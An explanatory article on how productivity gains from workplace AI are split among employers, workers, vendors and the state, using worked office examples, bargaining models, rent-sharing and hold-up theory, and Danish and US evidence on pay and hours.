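# Bargaining over how the gains from workplace AI are divided

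## What counts as a gain from workplace AI, and how can workers share it?

Workplace AI is software that does part of a job, or helps a person do it, by drafting text, writing computer code, answering customers or sorting documents. When it lets people finish the same work in fewer hours, the employer may keep the saving as profit, or staff may receive some of it as higher pay or a shorter week. Employers, unions and elected staff bodies bargain over this division, and governments sometimes settle part of it by law. The paper *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem* attributes the division to institutions and policy, not to the technology, and points to the gap that has opened between wages and productivity since the 1970s.

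Productivity is output per hour worked. A gain here means the value of the extra output or saved hours that AI brings, minus the cost of the AI. If the software costs as much as the saved hours are worth, productivity rises but there is no gain to share.

### One office and four uses of the same saving

Suppose an office has 100 staff who each work 40 hours a week at $30 an hour, so the firm pays $120,000 a week for 4,000 hours of work. The firm then rents an AI tool for $2,000 a week, and the same work takes 3,600 hours. The 400 saved hours would have cost $12,000, so the net gain after the fee is $10,000 a week. Productivity has risen by 11.1%, since 4,000 divided by 3,600 is 1.111.

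The firm could cut ten jobs. Ninety people working 40 hours supply the 3,600 hours, the wage bill falls to $108,000 and the firm keeps the whole $10,000. The staff as a group lose $12,000 a week, of which $2,000 goes to the vendor that sells the AI. Whether the wider economy is better off depends on what happens to the ten. If they soon find work that pays as well, they produce output that did not exist before, which is the standard economic defence of letting firms shed staff. If they stay unemployed, the firm's gain comes largely from their lost wages.

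The firm could instead give workers the time back. If they work a 36-hour week for the same $1,200, everyone keeps a job and hourly pay rises to $33.33. But the firm still pays $120,000 in wages plus the fee for the tool, so it is $2,000 a week worse off than before it rented the tool. Cutting each weekly wage by $20, or 1.7%, would close the gap.

A compromise is to cut the ten jobs and pay half the gain to the remaining 90 workers. Each of them gets about $55 more a week, a raise of about 4.6%. The 90 and the firm split the gain evenly, but total pay falls by $7,000 a week because the ten who left lose their wages.

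Finally, the firm could keep jobs and hours the same and produce 11% more work. If somebody buys the extra output, it is worth about $13,300 a week at the old cost of labour, more than the $12,000 saved by cutting hours. A law firm with clients waiting can sell the extra work, but a payroll department has no use for more payslips.

| Use of the saving | Staff and weekly hours | Weekly pay each | Total pay | Firm's weekly position |
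|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fewer staff, firm keeps the gain | 90 at 40 hours | $1,200 | $108,000 | $10,000 better |
| Shorter week, same weekly pay | 100 at 36 hours | $1,200 | $120,000 | $2,000 worse |
| Ten fewer staff, half the gain paid out | 90 at 40 hours | about $1,256 | $113,000 | $5,000 better |
| Same hours, 11% more output | 100 at 40 hours | $1,200 | $120,000 | $2,000 worse until it sells the extra |

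Economists define pass-through as the fraction of a productivity gain that shows up in workers' pay. It is zero with ten fewer staff and no raise, about 0.42 with the 4.6% raise, and 1 with the 36-hour week, because hourly pay then rises as much as productivity. An outside option is what a worker or an employer would get if they failed to agree, such as a job elsewhere or a replacement hire. Bargaining power is the share of the joint surplus that a side obtains, from 0 to 1, so an even split of the $10,000 means 0.5 each.

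The labour share is the part of national or company income that goes to workers. In the first row of the table, the office's labour share falls because its wage bill shrinks while its sales stay the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US labour share at 53.0% of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure reflects everything that affects pay and profits, and AI may account for little of it.

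### Who else can take the gain

Vendors, customers and the state can also take part of the gain. If the vendor raises its fee from $2,000 to $8,000, the net gain shrinks to $4,000 before the employer and staff begin to negotiate, and at $12,000 nothing is left. Competition between vendors limits such increases. If every rival office rents the same tool, firms will cut prices to win business, and the $10,000 will go to customers as cheaper services, though some of those customers may be workers elsewhere. The state takes its share through tax, and the Economic Security Project, a US advocacy group, wants to reform the tax code to spread the wealth from AI. In the office, a 25% profit tax would raise $2,500 from the first row's $10,000, but the state would also lose the income tax on ten salaries.

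### What a worker's share can look like

Pay is the simplest way to share the gain, either as a permanent raise or as a bonus the employer can let lapse. Workers can also take their share as shorter hours, which can save jobs. Suppose the firm in the third row spent its $5,000 on shorter hours instead of raises. It could keep 94 people working about 38.3 hours a week at the old weekly pay of $1,200 and come out $5,200 ahead. Four more people would have work, but nobody would get a raise. Cutting each worker's hours so that the same work employs more people is called work-sharing. The Economic Security Project raises it as a possible answer to AI job losses, but also asks whether salaries would shrink to four days' worth.

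According to NDTV's *OpenAI proposes a four-day work week to share AI productivity gains*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants governments to encourage trials of a 32-hour week with no loss of pay or output. The hours saved would then become a permanently shorter week or paid leave that workers can save up. OpenAI also suggested "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity. In the example office, a shorter week with the same pay and output leaves the employer worse off by exactly the vendor's fee, so governments would probably have to offer money to encourage it.

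A job guarantee costs the firm no cash when it signs. If ten people a year leave voluntarily, the office reaches 90 staff within a year without dismissing anyone, and the firm gives up only part of the first year's saving. The guarantee may be worth far more than 4.6% to the ten people who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Retraining helps most when the firm has other work for the people it retrains. Staff can also take their part of the gain as a claim on future gains, through company shares or a fund the employer pays into (half the office's gain comes to $260,000 a year). Both keep paying if the savings from AI grow. Shares also tie a worker's savings to the employer that pays their wages, so a bad year for the firm can hurt both.

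### Easier work and harder work

Some of the gain from workplace AI never appears in a company's accounts. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea and asked how AI had changed both the time their tasks took and the amount they produced. The two changes had almost no correlation (0.008). They interpret this to mean that people who finished sooner mostly had an easier day instead of producing more. Vague answers from memory could also produce a correlation near zero, so the finding is suggestive at best. Still, if AI gives 100 people in an office four easier hours a week each, they share in the gain without any agreement, and the employer can take it back by raising targets.

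AI can also add to people's workloads. Laura Counts, writing for the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed Xingqi Maggie Ye about an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology company, for which Ye watched people at work and held more than 40 interviews. Staff took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues, sent prompts to AI tools over lunch and in the evening, and kept several jobs running at once, often without being asked. Ye worries that this extra effort then becomes the expected standard. The study covered only one company and had no comparison group. Unions NSW's *AI fails to reduce workloads as unpaid overtime becomes further entrenched* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of Australian workers had seen no lighter workload from AI, and one in eight had done more unpaid overtime since it arrived. Unions NSW is a union federation that campaigns on the subject,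 and overtime can rise for reasons other than AI.

If the 90 remaining staff get their 4.6% raise but each works two unpaid hours a week to keep up, they earn about $1,256 for 42 hours. That is $29.89 an hour, less than the $30 they started with, even though their pay slips show a raise.

### The channels

A collective agreement is a contract on pay and conditions between a union and one or more employers. A company agreement binds a single firm. In sectoral bargaining, a union and an employers' association set terms for a whole industry, so that competing firms bear the same cost. A new-technology agreement is a collective agreement on how and on what terms an employer introduces new equipment or software.

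Coverage is the percentage of workers whose terms of employment are set by a collective agreement, whether or not they belong to a union. Across the rich countries in the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*, it fell from 47% in 1985 to 33.6% in 2023/24, while union membership halved from 30% to 15% of employees. Coverage exceeds membership because an agreement signed by an employers' association usually applies to everyone in its member firms, and some governments extend such agreements to the whole industry. High coverage can make a weak system look stronger than it is, since the count may include expired agreements whose terms still apply by law.

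A works council is a body elected by a workplace's employees, with legal rights to be informed, to be consulted and, on some matters, to give or refuse consent. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, explains how these rights apply to AI in Germany. The employer must inform the council during planning, consult it about the effects on staff, and get its agreement before introducing software capable of monitoring them. If AI leads to a major restructuring, the council can also require a social plan, which compensates the people who lose out, but it cannot make the employer drop the restructuring.

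A German works council mostly cannot negotiate ordinary pay. Section 77(3) of the Works Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, bars a council and an employer from making their own agreement on pay that a collective agreement sets or normally sets, unless that agreement allows it. So in a German version of the example office, the council would handle training, monitoring and the terms of departure, and a union would usually have to win the 4.6%. Section 91 lets the council demand relief or compensation for extra strain, but only where the change plainly contradicts what is known about fitting work to people.

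Even without a union, workers can gain from laws that lower standard hours, the weekly hours beyond which overtime is due. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano want a 32-hour week without cuts to weekly pay or benefits, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*. Under company profit-sharing, an employer pays staff a portion of its profits, but it can end the scheme if no contract backs it.

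### Why saved minutes are hard to count

All the calculations above assume the figure of 3,600 hours. In a real office, someone has to establish that figure, and the two sides may disagree on how.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, distinguishes two ways of measuring the time AI saves. The stopwatch view counts whatever time the clock records. The ledger view compares the whole job with and without the tool, up to the point where somebody uses the result. For example, suppose two analysts each have to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand, and both start from an AI draft with two wrong figures. One checks the draft against the sources, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft as it is and finishes in six. On the stopwatch view, the second analyst saved 28 more minutes, but that leaves out the time someone else will spend dealing with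 the errors later.

Lijo turns this into a break-even point. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix (18 divided by 0.03). In the office example, forty extra errors a week, at five hours each, would take up 200 of the 400 saved hours and cut the net gain from $10,000 to $4,000. If another department or a customer fixes the errors, the gain calculated from the office's own timesheets will still be $10,000. A bonus for minutes saved would also reward analysts who did not check their work.

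Even with accurate timing, employers and workers can disagree about whether AI saves time, because there are several ways to average the results. Lijo constructs a case in which a tool slows down short tasks and speeds up long ones. Averaged across tasks with a geometric mean, work takes 10.5% longer with AI, but the total time falls by 10.4%. The employer's payroll depends on the total, while a worker who does only short tasks could truthfully report that the tool slows them down.

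People's own estimates of how much time AI saves them can also be wrong. In a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 took about 20% longer on their tasks, although they had expected to save time (Rogelberg 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*). Those tools are long out of date, but when METR tried again from August 2025 with newer ones, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) judged the new data unreliable and thought they probably understated the speed-up. Employers have the same problem once everyone uses the tool, because there is nobody left to compare with.

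If each task is done only once, with AI or without it, even a clean trial can establish the average saving but not which tasks the tool speeded up. When Lijo reanalysed METR's first trial, the data were compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the 246 tasks. Such results are a poor basis for paying individuals for their own AI savings, but a better basis for paying a whole team.

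Employers and unions may also disagree about what caused a gain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes labour productivity as the joint effect of many influences, including technology, investment, the organisation of production, managerial skill and the effort of the workforce. An office that rents an AI tool will often redesign its procedures in the same year, and its staff will spend weeks learning to use the tool. The employer has an interest in crediting the investment, and the union in crediting the staff. They can avoid this dispute by sharing any rise in output per hour, whatever its source. This requires little more than counting hours and output, but it also means that staff lose their bonus in a year when orders fall sharply, however well the AI worked.

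## What decides how much of a gain workers get?

Once an employer and its staff agree on the size of a gain, they still have to divide it. Economists usually analyse that division with a formula built on the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, which dates from 1950. It starts from the outside options of the worker and the firm. Whatever the two produce together beyond the sum of those options is the surplus. Pay equals the worker's outside option plus the worker's bargaining power times the surplus:

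w = o + β(y − o − f)

Here w is pay, o is the worker's outside option, β (beta) is the worker's bargaining power, y is the value of what the worker produces minus the cost of any AI, and f is what the firm could earn from the job without that worker.

The formula follows from a rule for choosing the pay, w. By agreeing, the worker gains w − o and the firm gains y − w − f. Nash's solution is the pay that makes the product of these two gains largest. When one side is stronger, economists raise the gains to the powers β and 1 − β, so the product becomes (w − o)^β × (y − w − f)^(1 − β). This product is largest when the worker gets the fraction β of the surplus and the firm gets the rest.

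### How a productive worker can end up with a pay cut

A worker produces $1,600 a week and could earn $1,000 elsewhere. The firm would earn nothing from the job if it were vacant, so the surplus is $600. With bargaining power of 0.3, the worker gets $180 of the surplus and is paid $1,180 a week.

An AI tool then raises the worker's output to $1,900. The surplus grows to $900 and pay to $1,270. The worker gets $90 of the extra $300, or 30%. Output rises by 18.8% and pay by 7.6%, a pass-through of about 0.41.

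Vendors rarely sell such a tool to only one firm, though. If other employers in the trade use it to employ fewer people, the worker's other job offers get worse. When outside pay drops to $800, pay at the firm drops to $1,130, $50 less than before the AI arrived. If AI alone could earn the firm $500 in that job, pay falls further to $980, even if the firm never uses AI alone.

| Situation | Output | Worker's outside option | Firm's outside option | Surplus | Pay |
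|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,600 | $1,000 | $0 | $600 | $1,180 |
| AI raises output | $1,900 | $1,000 | $0 | $900 | $1,270 |
| Outside pay falls as well | $1,900 | $800 | $0 | $1,100 | $1,130 |
| AI alone could also earn $500 | $1,900 | $800 | $500 | $600 | $980 |

The worker's bargaining power is 0.3 throughout, so the whole decline comes from the outside options. Each dollar lost from the worker's outside pay lowers the wage by 70 cents, so a fall of about $129 cancels the $90 raise. The worker would need bargaining power of about 0.63 to bring the wage from $980 back to $1,180. If AI alone could earn $1,100 in the job, there would be no surplus left, and the firm would have no reason to employ anyone in it.

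A union can change the outside options as well as β. When one person quits, the firm has 99 others and a vacancy it can fill, but when all 100 stop work it may have nothing to sell. A strike fund gives members something to live on during a strike. AI that keeps answering customers while members are out weakens the union, even if that AI does little in a normal week. Union jobs in the same town can also raise pay for non-union workers, because they might be able to leave for one of those jobs.

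Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, argue that globalisation, deindustrialisation, market concentration and new technology have all cut the labour share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power. They measure that power by the cost of losing a job, which in the formula is part of o, not β. Better unemployment benefits would therefore raise o without any change in union law.

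### Automation as a threat

The $500 in the last row of the table is only a threat, but Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, argue that such threats matter for the whole US economy. In their model, a firm can either hire a worker or automate the job. The threat to automate grows in good times, when a shortage of workers would normally push wages up, so wages rise less and unemployment swings more. In an earlier version, Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers?*, the option to automate also benefits job seekers, because it makes an open position worth more to a firm and so leads firms to post more vacancies. Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, nevertheless attribute a substantial part of the fall in the US labour share to automation. These results come from a business-cycle model fitted to national data from before generative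 AI.

*Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) combines a large US household survey with an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. It finds that the threat of automation lowered wages even without adoption, and also reduced the extra pay for experience. The effect was larger where unions were more common, which the formula implies if unions give workers more bargaining power. When the firm's outside option improves by $500, a worker with bargaining power of 0.3 loses $150 and one with 0.6 loses $300. However, the index is a rough measure, and jobs that are easy to automate may pay badly for other reasons.

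The pattern is different in Germany. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) calculates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of the last euro they produce. The paper also finds that exposure to industrial robots gave employers more power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. The two findings are hard to reconcile because one concerns pay in occupations that machines might take over, while the other concerns the gap between output and pay in regions where robots were spreading.

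Workers may help make an employer's threat to replace them with AI credible, because their emails, call recordings and documents can train the system. Many workers would like to own that data individually and sell it, but the model in *Labor as Capital* (2025) shows how this can backfire. Suppose one person's records in an office of 100 are enough to train a system that raises what AI alone could earn in every job by $50 a week. If workers have bargaining power of 0.3, each person's pay falls by 30% of that, or $15 a week, for a total loss of $1,500. The person selling the records loses only $15 a week, so they would profit from any weekly price above that. A union negotiating over the data for all 100 workers would take the whole $1,500 into account.

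### How much firms share in practice

Economists call pay above a worker's outside option a rent, and the link between a firm's success and its workers' pay rent-sharing. In *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies that match workers' records to their employers' and found that a firm with 10% more value added per worker typically pays 0.5% to 1.5% more. At that rate, the worker whose output rose by 18.8% would get $11 to $33 a week instead of $90.

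These estimates may understate workers' share of a lasting gain. Value added per worker varies from year to year, and a firm will not rewrite its pay scales because of one good quarter. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) provides a cleaner test. It links US patent applications filed between about 2001 and 2011 to the tax records of firms and workers, and compares first-time applicants whose application the patent office initially allowed with those it initially rejected. Before the decision, the two groups had similar levels and trends in outcomes. Among the fifth of patents with the highest predicted value, an initial allowance raised the surplus (pay plus earnings before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee a year. Pay rose by about $3,700 per employee, or 30 cents for each extra dollar of surplus.

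Those who worked at the firm in the year of the patent application got about 61 cents of each dollar of surplus, or 48 cents if inventors are left out. The gains were concentrated among men and the top half of earners, and company officers and inventors did especially well. New hires started on the same pay as before.

Kline and colleagues attribute this to the cost of replacing people. Replacing an experienced employee at one of these firms costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, so the firm pays its experienced staff extra to keep them. The pattern arose without strong job protection, which US workers generally lack, and probably without unions, since the median firm had only 17 employees.

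AI seems likely to raise pay less than a patent does. A patent stops rivals from copying the product, but rivals can rent the same AI tool, and competition can then erase the gain. In work such as customer support and writing, AI also tends to help beginners most. If a newcomer with a chatbot can soon match a colleague with ten years' experience, the colleague costs less to replace and loses the advantage that earned the 61 cents. Early Danish data show only modest effects of AI chatbots on pay.

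### Easier work, closer monitoring

AI can change pay without replacing anyone, by making a job easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model an employer who sees results but not effort. In an invented example, careful work always gives a good result, worth $2,000 a week, while minimal work gives one 80% of the time. The worker would want $400 to make up for the effort of careful work and $200 for minimal work, and has an outside option worth $550.

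The employer pays only for good results. Careful work raises the worker's chance of getting paid by 20 percentage points, so the extra $200 of effort is worthwhile only if a good result pays at least $1,000 (200 divided by 0.2). The employer pays $1,000 and makes a $1,000 profit. Accepting minimal work for $750 would have earned it an average profit of only $850.

AI now takes $100 off the effort of minimal work and $50 off the effort of careful work, because a chatbot can quickly write a passable draft while checking it is still hard. The gap in effort widens from $200 to $250, and the pay needed to keep the worker careful rises to $1,250. That would leave the employer with $750, so it does better to settle for minimal work at $650, which leaves it $950 on average. Pay falls by 35%, and the firm is $50 a week worse off than before the AI. Refusing to buy AI may not prevent this, because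 staff use chatbots on their own accounts.

The result depends on AI helping more with mediocre work than with good work, and a tool that mainly caught errors could have the opposite effect. Fahn and colleagues cite experiments that support their assumption, but they have not tested the predicted shift to worse jobs. The result also depends on workers' outside options. If workers had better alternatives, the employer would have to pay more for minimal work and would be more likely to keep the good job. Fahn and colleagues add that stronger bargaining power for workers, for instance through unions, makes good jobs more likely to survive. If so, some bargaining would increase the gain as well as divide it.

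If the employer in the example could monitor effort directly, it could demand careful work and pay $900 for it, which covers the outside option and the $350 of effort that remains. The firm would make $1,100, and the worker would be no better off than in another job. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) describes how AI and data analytics make effort easier to observe, and studies what happens when workers have a say over monitoring. The German works councils' right to refuse monitoring software is also worth money, because the employer needs their agreement to make $1,100 instead of $950.

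Some employers let software set pay. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* uses an audit of 500 vendors of AI for managing staff to trace the practice from ride-hailing and food-delivery apps to health care, customer service, logistics and retail. The audit is better evidence of what vendors sell than of how employers use it. Still, if each worker's pay comes from a formula that nobody else can see, staff cannot easily tell what a colleague gets for the same work, and a union has no pay scale to bargain over.

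### Pay alone, or pay, jobs and hours together

So far the firm and the worker have bargained over pay only. Most unions also negotiate a wage and leave the employer to decide how many people to employ at that wage. *Is Collective Bargaining Pareto Efficient?* (Lawson 2008) surveys why economists think this wastes money.

Suppose an office has 100 workers, and AI now does much of the work that ten of them used to do. The other 90 each produce $1,600 a week and the ten each produce $1,100. All of them could earn $1,000 a week elsewhere. The union and the firm agree on pay of $1,200, and the firm then lays off the ten, because each would cost it $100 a week more than they produce. It makes $36,000 a week from the 90 who stay. But each of the ten produced $100 a week more in the office than they could earn elsewhere, so the layoffs lose $1,000 a week in total. If the two sides instead agreed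 to keep all 100 workers at $1,185, the firm would make $36,500 a week, and the workers' combined gain over what they could earn elsewhere would be $18,500 instead of $18,000.

The economists Ian McDonald and Robert Solow worked out this kind of bargain in *Wage bargaining and employment* (1981, reprinted in 1992), starting from the puzzle that changes in demand so often move employment a lot and real wages very little. Under joint bargaining, the two sides may still agree to cut jobs. If the AI had cut the output of the ten workers to $900, both sides would be better off if those workers left with a severance payment.

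Workers and firms can include hours in the same bargain, although Kaufman (2002), in *Models of Union Wage Determination*, notes that most models treat hours as fixed. Suppose the last four hours of a worker's week are worth $30 each to the firm, and the worker values the free time at $35 an hour. Dropping those hours costs the firm $120 and is worth $140 to the worker, so any cut in weekly pay between $120 and $140 leaves both better off. Where AI makes extra output hard to sell, the last hours of the week are worth less to the firm, and this trade becomes easier to agree on.

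One obstacle to the $1,185 deal is that 90 workers have to give up $15 a week each so that ten colleagues can stay. Kaufman describes models in which a union follows its median member, the one in the middle of the seniority list. If the firm lays off the newest people first, that member is safe and will vote for $1,200. The other obstacle is that the employer can still gain by laying off the ten after signing, so the agreement has to fix the number of jobs. Unions have often used rules on crew size instead, and US West Coast dockworkers gave up many of theirs in 1960 in return for money and job security. But *Efficient Bargains and the McDonald-Solow Conjecture* (Clark, 1990) shows that setting the number of workers per machine does not generally lead to the same result as setting the number of jobs.

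Researchers have tested whether unions bargain over jobs as well as wages. If the employer alone decides on jobs, employment should depend on the negotiated wage and not on what workers could earn elsewhere. If the two sides bargain over jobs too, outside pay should also matter. *Efficient and Inefficient Employment Outcomes* found that it did in Canadian private-sector union contracts signed between 1978 and 1984, and its tests favoured joint bargaining. Lawson ran two such tests on the Canadian Pacific Railway for 1957 to 1986. One moderately supported the view that the employer decides on jobs, and the other was mostly indeterminate.

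### Does sharing the gain deter investment?

Employers have a serious objection to bargaining over these gains. A firm has to pay for a new system before it earns anything from it, and a union can then demand a share of the returns without having borne any of the cost. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, showed that if the two sides cannot sign a binding contract, any union power lowers investment.

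Suppose a firm could build its own AI system for $10,000 per worker, with no resale value, and get $15,000 of extra output per worker from it over the years. If the union has bargaining power of 0.3 and negotiates after the firm has spent the money, it gets $4,500, leaving the firm $10,500, a profit of $500. With power of 0.4, the union would get $6,000 and the firm would lose $1,000. Expecting this loss, the firm does not build the system, so the stronger union gets nothing. Grout's general model also has a level of bargaining power beyond which the union itself loses. Below that level, the firm still invests too little, because it acts as if capital cost more than its price. With union power of 0.3, the $10,000 system has to earn almost $14,300 to be worth building.

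Long-lived equipment makes the problem worse. Kaufman summarises an argument by the economist Barry Hirsch that union members, especially older ones, care less about returns that arrive after they retire. They cannot sell their jobs or leave them to their children, so it may be rational for them to push wages up now and let the plant run down. Palagashvili and Sharfuddin (2025), writing for the free-market Mercatus Center, link the monopoly powers of US unions to the decline of manufacturing in the Rust Belt. They favour voluntary unions and several competing forms of collective representation.

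The usual reply is that the firm and the union can agree to deduct the cost of the investment first. In the example, they would then share $5,000, and even a union with bargaining power of 0.4 would leave the firm with $3,000. This requires a contract that lasts as long as the investment, or a relationship in which both sides expect to bargain again. *Rent-sharing, Holdup, and Wages* (Card, Devicienti and Maida, 2013) describes other protections. A firm that can still cancel its next investment may be able to negotiate lower wages now, and a firm that borrows to invest can argue that its lenders must be repaid first. In theory, firms may even invest more when they invest before bargaining. In *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?*, productive firms invest heavily to show workers that they are good places to work, and this can outweigh the hold-up.

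Card, Devicienti and Maida also tested the objection with records from the Veneto region of Italy. If workers took a share of returns without allowing for the cost of capital, firms with more capital per worker would pay no less than other firms with the same value added. They paid less, by about the amount expected if the two sides deducted the full cost of capital, roughly 10% a year, before sharing the rest. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out some hold-up. However, the Veneto paper also lists six studies that found that unions reduced investment, against one that found no significant effect and another that found none for German works councils. The Italian result shows that workers and firms can share gains after deducting capital costs, but it does not prove that unions elsewhere do so.

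How much workers gain from AI depends a lot on whether their firm builds the system or rents it. A subscription that the firm can cancel next month gives the union little leverage, because the firm has not sunk much money into the AI itself. The vendor has sunk billions into its models, but it does not bargain with its customers' staff. The firm still has to spend money it cannot recover on cleaning up its data, rewriting its procedures and training people, which gives the union some leverage.

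Workers also face a hold-up problem, because they cannot take back what they have taught a system. In an online survey experiment reported in *Labor as Capital*, some workers were told that employers might use surveillance data to train AI. Those workers said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. These were stated intentions, and workers may act differently when a manager asks for the documents. But a firm that needs its staff to explain how they handle difficult cases has a reason to promise them something in return, and to make the promise last as long as the system does.

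## Who has received the gains from workplace AI so far?

If workers were getting a large part of the gains from AI, their pay should have risen after they began to use it. Denmark is one of the best places to check, because its tax authorities record everyone's pay and hours each month, and most people in jobs where chatbots are useful negotiate pay with their employer every year. American researchers have rougher data and have reached conflicting conclusions.

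### Denmark: saved time, unchanged pay

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. Together with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and each time about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered. They matched the answers to tax records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

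The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that AI users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Pay did not move, and records through June 2024 ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 1%. The paper estimated that 3% to 7% of the value of the time saved was passed through to workers' pay. For a worker in the example office earning $1,200 a week, the time saved is worth about $34, of which the worker would get between $1 and $2.35.

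The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), adds pay records up to December 2024 and again finds no change in earnings or hours, this time ruling out average effects above 2%. Its main text gives neither an average time saving nor a pass-through rate, so the 2.8% time saving and the 3% to 7% pass-through come only from the 2025 version. In the revision, about 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took extra breaks or leisure (people could give more than one answer).

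Humlum and Vestergaard found no raise among workers who used chatbots daily, who said they saved more than an hour a day, or whose employers supplied both the tool and the training. Software developers and marketers, whose pay employers can set individually, did no better than teachers, whose pay is set centrally. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

Chatbot users earned more than non-users with the same occupation and background, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use and 4% where it did not. The gap between these workers was just as large before ChatGPT existed, so anyone who compared them only in 2024 would have wrongly attributed it to AI.

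The exception was people who changed occupation. Chatbot users were more likely than others to do so, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes between November 2022 and December 2024. There were too few of them to shift the average, and people often change occupation for better pay with or without AI. Still, the bargaining formula is a reason to expect faster growth for this group, since a better offer elsewhere raises pay even when the current employer shares none of the gains.

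The Danish results fit ordinary rent-sharing about as well as no sharing at all. At the rate of rent-sharing that Card and colleagues found to be typical, a gain of 2.8% would raise pay by only 0.14% to 0.42%, which neither version of the study could have detected. Even someone who saves one hour of a 7.5-hour day could expect a raise of only 0.7% to 2%. The 1% limit in the 2025 version does, however, mean that users got no more than about a third of the value of their saved time as pay.

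The comparison would also miss any change in pay across a whole occupation, users and non-users alike, for instance if AI worsened everyone's outside options. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of this and found few. Among non-users, 99.5% reported no effect on their earnings, and the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in the economy stayed at 20%.

### Longer days and higher pay in American data

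*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that people in the United States work longer in jobs exposed to AI. The study used one-day diaries from the American Time Use Survey, completed by 124,385 people outside the technology industry between 2004 and 2023. To measure exposure, it used a GPT language model to score how closely each occupation's tasks matched about 9,000 influential AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, the working week grew by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

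They offer and test three reasons for the longer hours. AI can make an hour of work more productive, which makes longer hours worth more, and both hours and hourly wages did rise with exposure to AI. AI can also make people easier to monitor. When offices sent staff home in 2020, hours rose more in jobs suited to AI monitoring than in other jobs that people could do remotely. The third reason is workers' weak bargaining power. Hours grew most where a few employers dominated local hiring, which let firms keep the gains, and where firms competed hard for customers, who received the gains as lower prices or better products.

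Chatbots alone are unlikely to explain the 3.75 hours. That is more than 10% of the average working week in the sample, and it appeared within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Even in late 2024, at the Danish workplaces that did most to promote chatbots, only 28% of workers used them daily. The exposure measure is also based on what AI patents describe, not on actual use of AI, so anything else that lengthened the day in office jobs during 2023 would look like an AI effect.

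A smaller rise in hours could be real, though, and consistent with the Danish result. Payroll records contain the hours an employer reports, while diaries also include time spent on email after dinner. If AI has mainly added unpaid work, it would appear in the diaries but not in the Danish records.

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found a more positive result in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. After ChatGPT's release, weekly earnings in occupations more exposed to AI rose by $89 more, in 2010 prices, than in a comparison group of less exposed ones, and unemployment hardly changed. The study used monthly US household survey data from January 2010 to August 2025 and measured exposure by the share of an occupation's tasks that people bring to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It compared each occupation in the more exposed half with a mix of less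 exposed ones, weighted so that the mix's pay had moved in line with the occupation's before ChatGPT.

I would not read the $89 as workers' share of the gain from AI, for several reasons.

The raw averages show a smaller gap, with $105 in the more exposed half and about $60 in the rest. In April 2024 the survey changed how it records the highest earnings, replacing a fixed cap of $2,884 a week with the average of the top 3%. Exposed occupations pay more, so this change would raise their recorded pay most. The gap opened mainly in 2024 and 2025.

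Average pay can also rise without anybody getting a raise. Suppose an office has 90 experienced staff on $1,250 a week and ten juniors on $800, an average of $1,205. If five juniors leave and the office doesn't replace them, the average rises to $1,226. There is some evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners, which would raise average pay in the same way.

### Profits, prices and the labour share in 2026

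Workplace AI has changed a great deal since the last Danish survey. In late 2024 it mostly meant asking a chatbot for help with a draft or some code. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Evidence for the period since the survey comes mainly from national statistics.

US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% while labour cost per unit of output fell 0.7%, as Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported. These figures imply that hourly pay grew at an annual rate of about 2.9%. Prices rose 3.6% in the year to September, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), so hourly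 pay bought slightly less even though workers produced more per hour.

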